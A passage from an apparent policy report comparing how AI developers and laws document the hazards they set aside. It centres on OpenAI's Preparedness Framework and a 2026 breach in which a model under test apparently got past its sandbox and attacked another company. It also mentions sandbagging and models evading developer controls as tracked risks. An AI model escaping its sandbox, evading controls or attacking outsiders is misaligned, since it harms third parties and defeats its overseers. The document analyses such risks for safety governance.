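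In April 2025, OpenAI revised its rules for deciding which dangerous abilities to track. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Cybersecurity met all five, but "Undermining Safeguards" and "Long-range Autonomy" did not yet, so OpenAI made them areas for research, along with deliberate underperformance in tests and nuclear and radiological risks.

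This public list of hazards that OpenAI had set aside for the time being is more than most of the documents above provide, but the announcement doesn't say which criterion each hazard failed. The breach would count heavily against the decision to set aside "Undermining Safeguards" if the reason was that the hazard was implausible, but if nobody could measure it, the decision would look more like an admission of ignorance. The rules for Yucca Mountain warn against excluding an important parameter simply because it is hard to quantify, and the same warning would make sense here.

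OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrated on release. It required sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" abilities, but required them during development only for a model that reached the more dangerous "Critical" level. OpenAI could still protect other models during development, and it did use sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running a model.

OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework on 28 May, less than two months before the breach. The framework lists loss of control as a risk, which includes a model evading its developer's controls and conduct that would be a serious crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it. But OpenAI called most of its levels for this risk exploratory. The framework applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only "in some cases". It also focuses on harms above 50 deaths or $1 billion,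 and the breach seems to have caused much less harm than that.

After the breach, OpenAI described the hazard more directly. In August it said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In September, Lehane called for a rule requiring companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models get past during development or evaluation.

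| Date | OpenAI document | What it contained about this kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | System card for o1 | A milder case inside a test, which OpenAI called benign |
| April 2025 | Updated Preparedness Framework | Undermining safeguards, as an area for research that did not yet meet the criteria for tracking |
| May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | Loss of control in general, with mostly exploratory levels |
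| August and September 2026, after the breach | Safety update and policy statement | The risk from testing, and a proposed duty to notify victims |

OpenAI had therefore named the general kind of failure, but none of the three earlier documents mentions the specific scenario of a model under test attacking another company, or gives a reason for dismissing it. Readers can't tell from these documents whether OpenAI's staff considered that scenario and rejected it or never thought of it.

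OpenAI wrote in November that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. This is one hint that the company may have treated the hazard as closed by a safeguard, as Larkfield did with hazard 11. A published entry reading "model attacks outsiders during a test: closed, sandbox" would have let security experts ask how OpenAI had tested the sandbox and how capable the model in those tests was. Nobody can say whether they would have found the weakness in time.

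### Which documents reach which level

The table shows where these documents fall on the four levels of reporting, from a verdict alone to a list with the reason and evidence for each hazard. Some documents fall on different levels for different hazards.

| Document | Level it reaches | What is missing | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot risk report, 2025 | Reason and evidence for each of nine pathways | Reasons for leaving other harms out | The public, with small redactions; METR saw the full text |
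| METR's review of the pilot | Reason for each open issue | The names of most settled issues | The public |
| Anthropic's February 2026 report, section on automated research | Verdict with main reasons | Much of the evidence | The public; METR saw more |
| Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verdict with main reasons, plus some open doubts | A hazard log, and a clear statement of what it excludes | The public |
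| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework update, 2025 | List of hazards set aside, with shared criteria | The criterion that each one failed | The public |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | General reasons for a few priorities | The justification for each model | The public |
| OpenAI's guidelines for training, 2026 | Undecided, with a heading for dissents | Who must record and answer them | Senior managers, and perhaps others |
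| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Reasons for accepting the systemic risks | An explicit duty to explain each excluded risk | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Summary of assessed risks and results | Risks screened out before assessment | The public; the state receives more on internal use in California |
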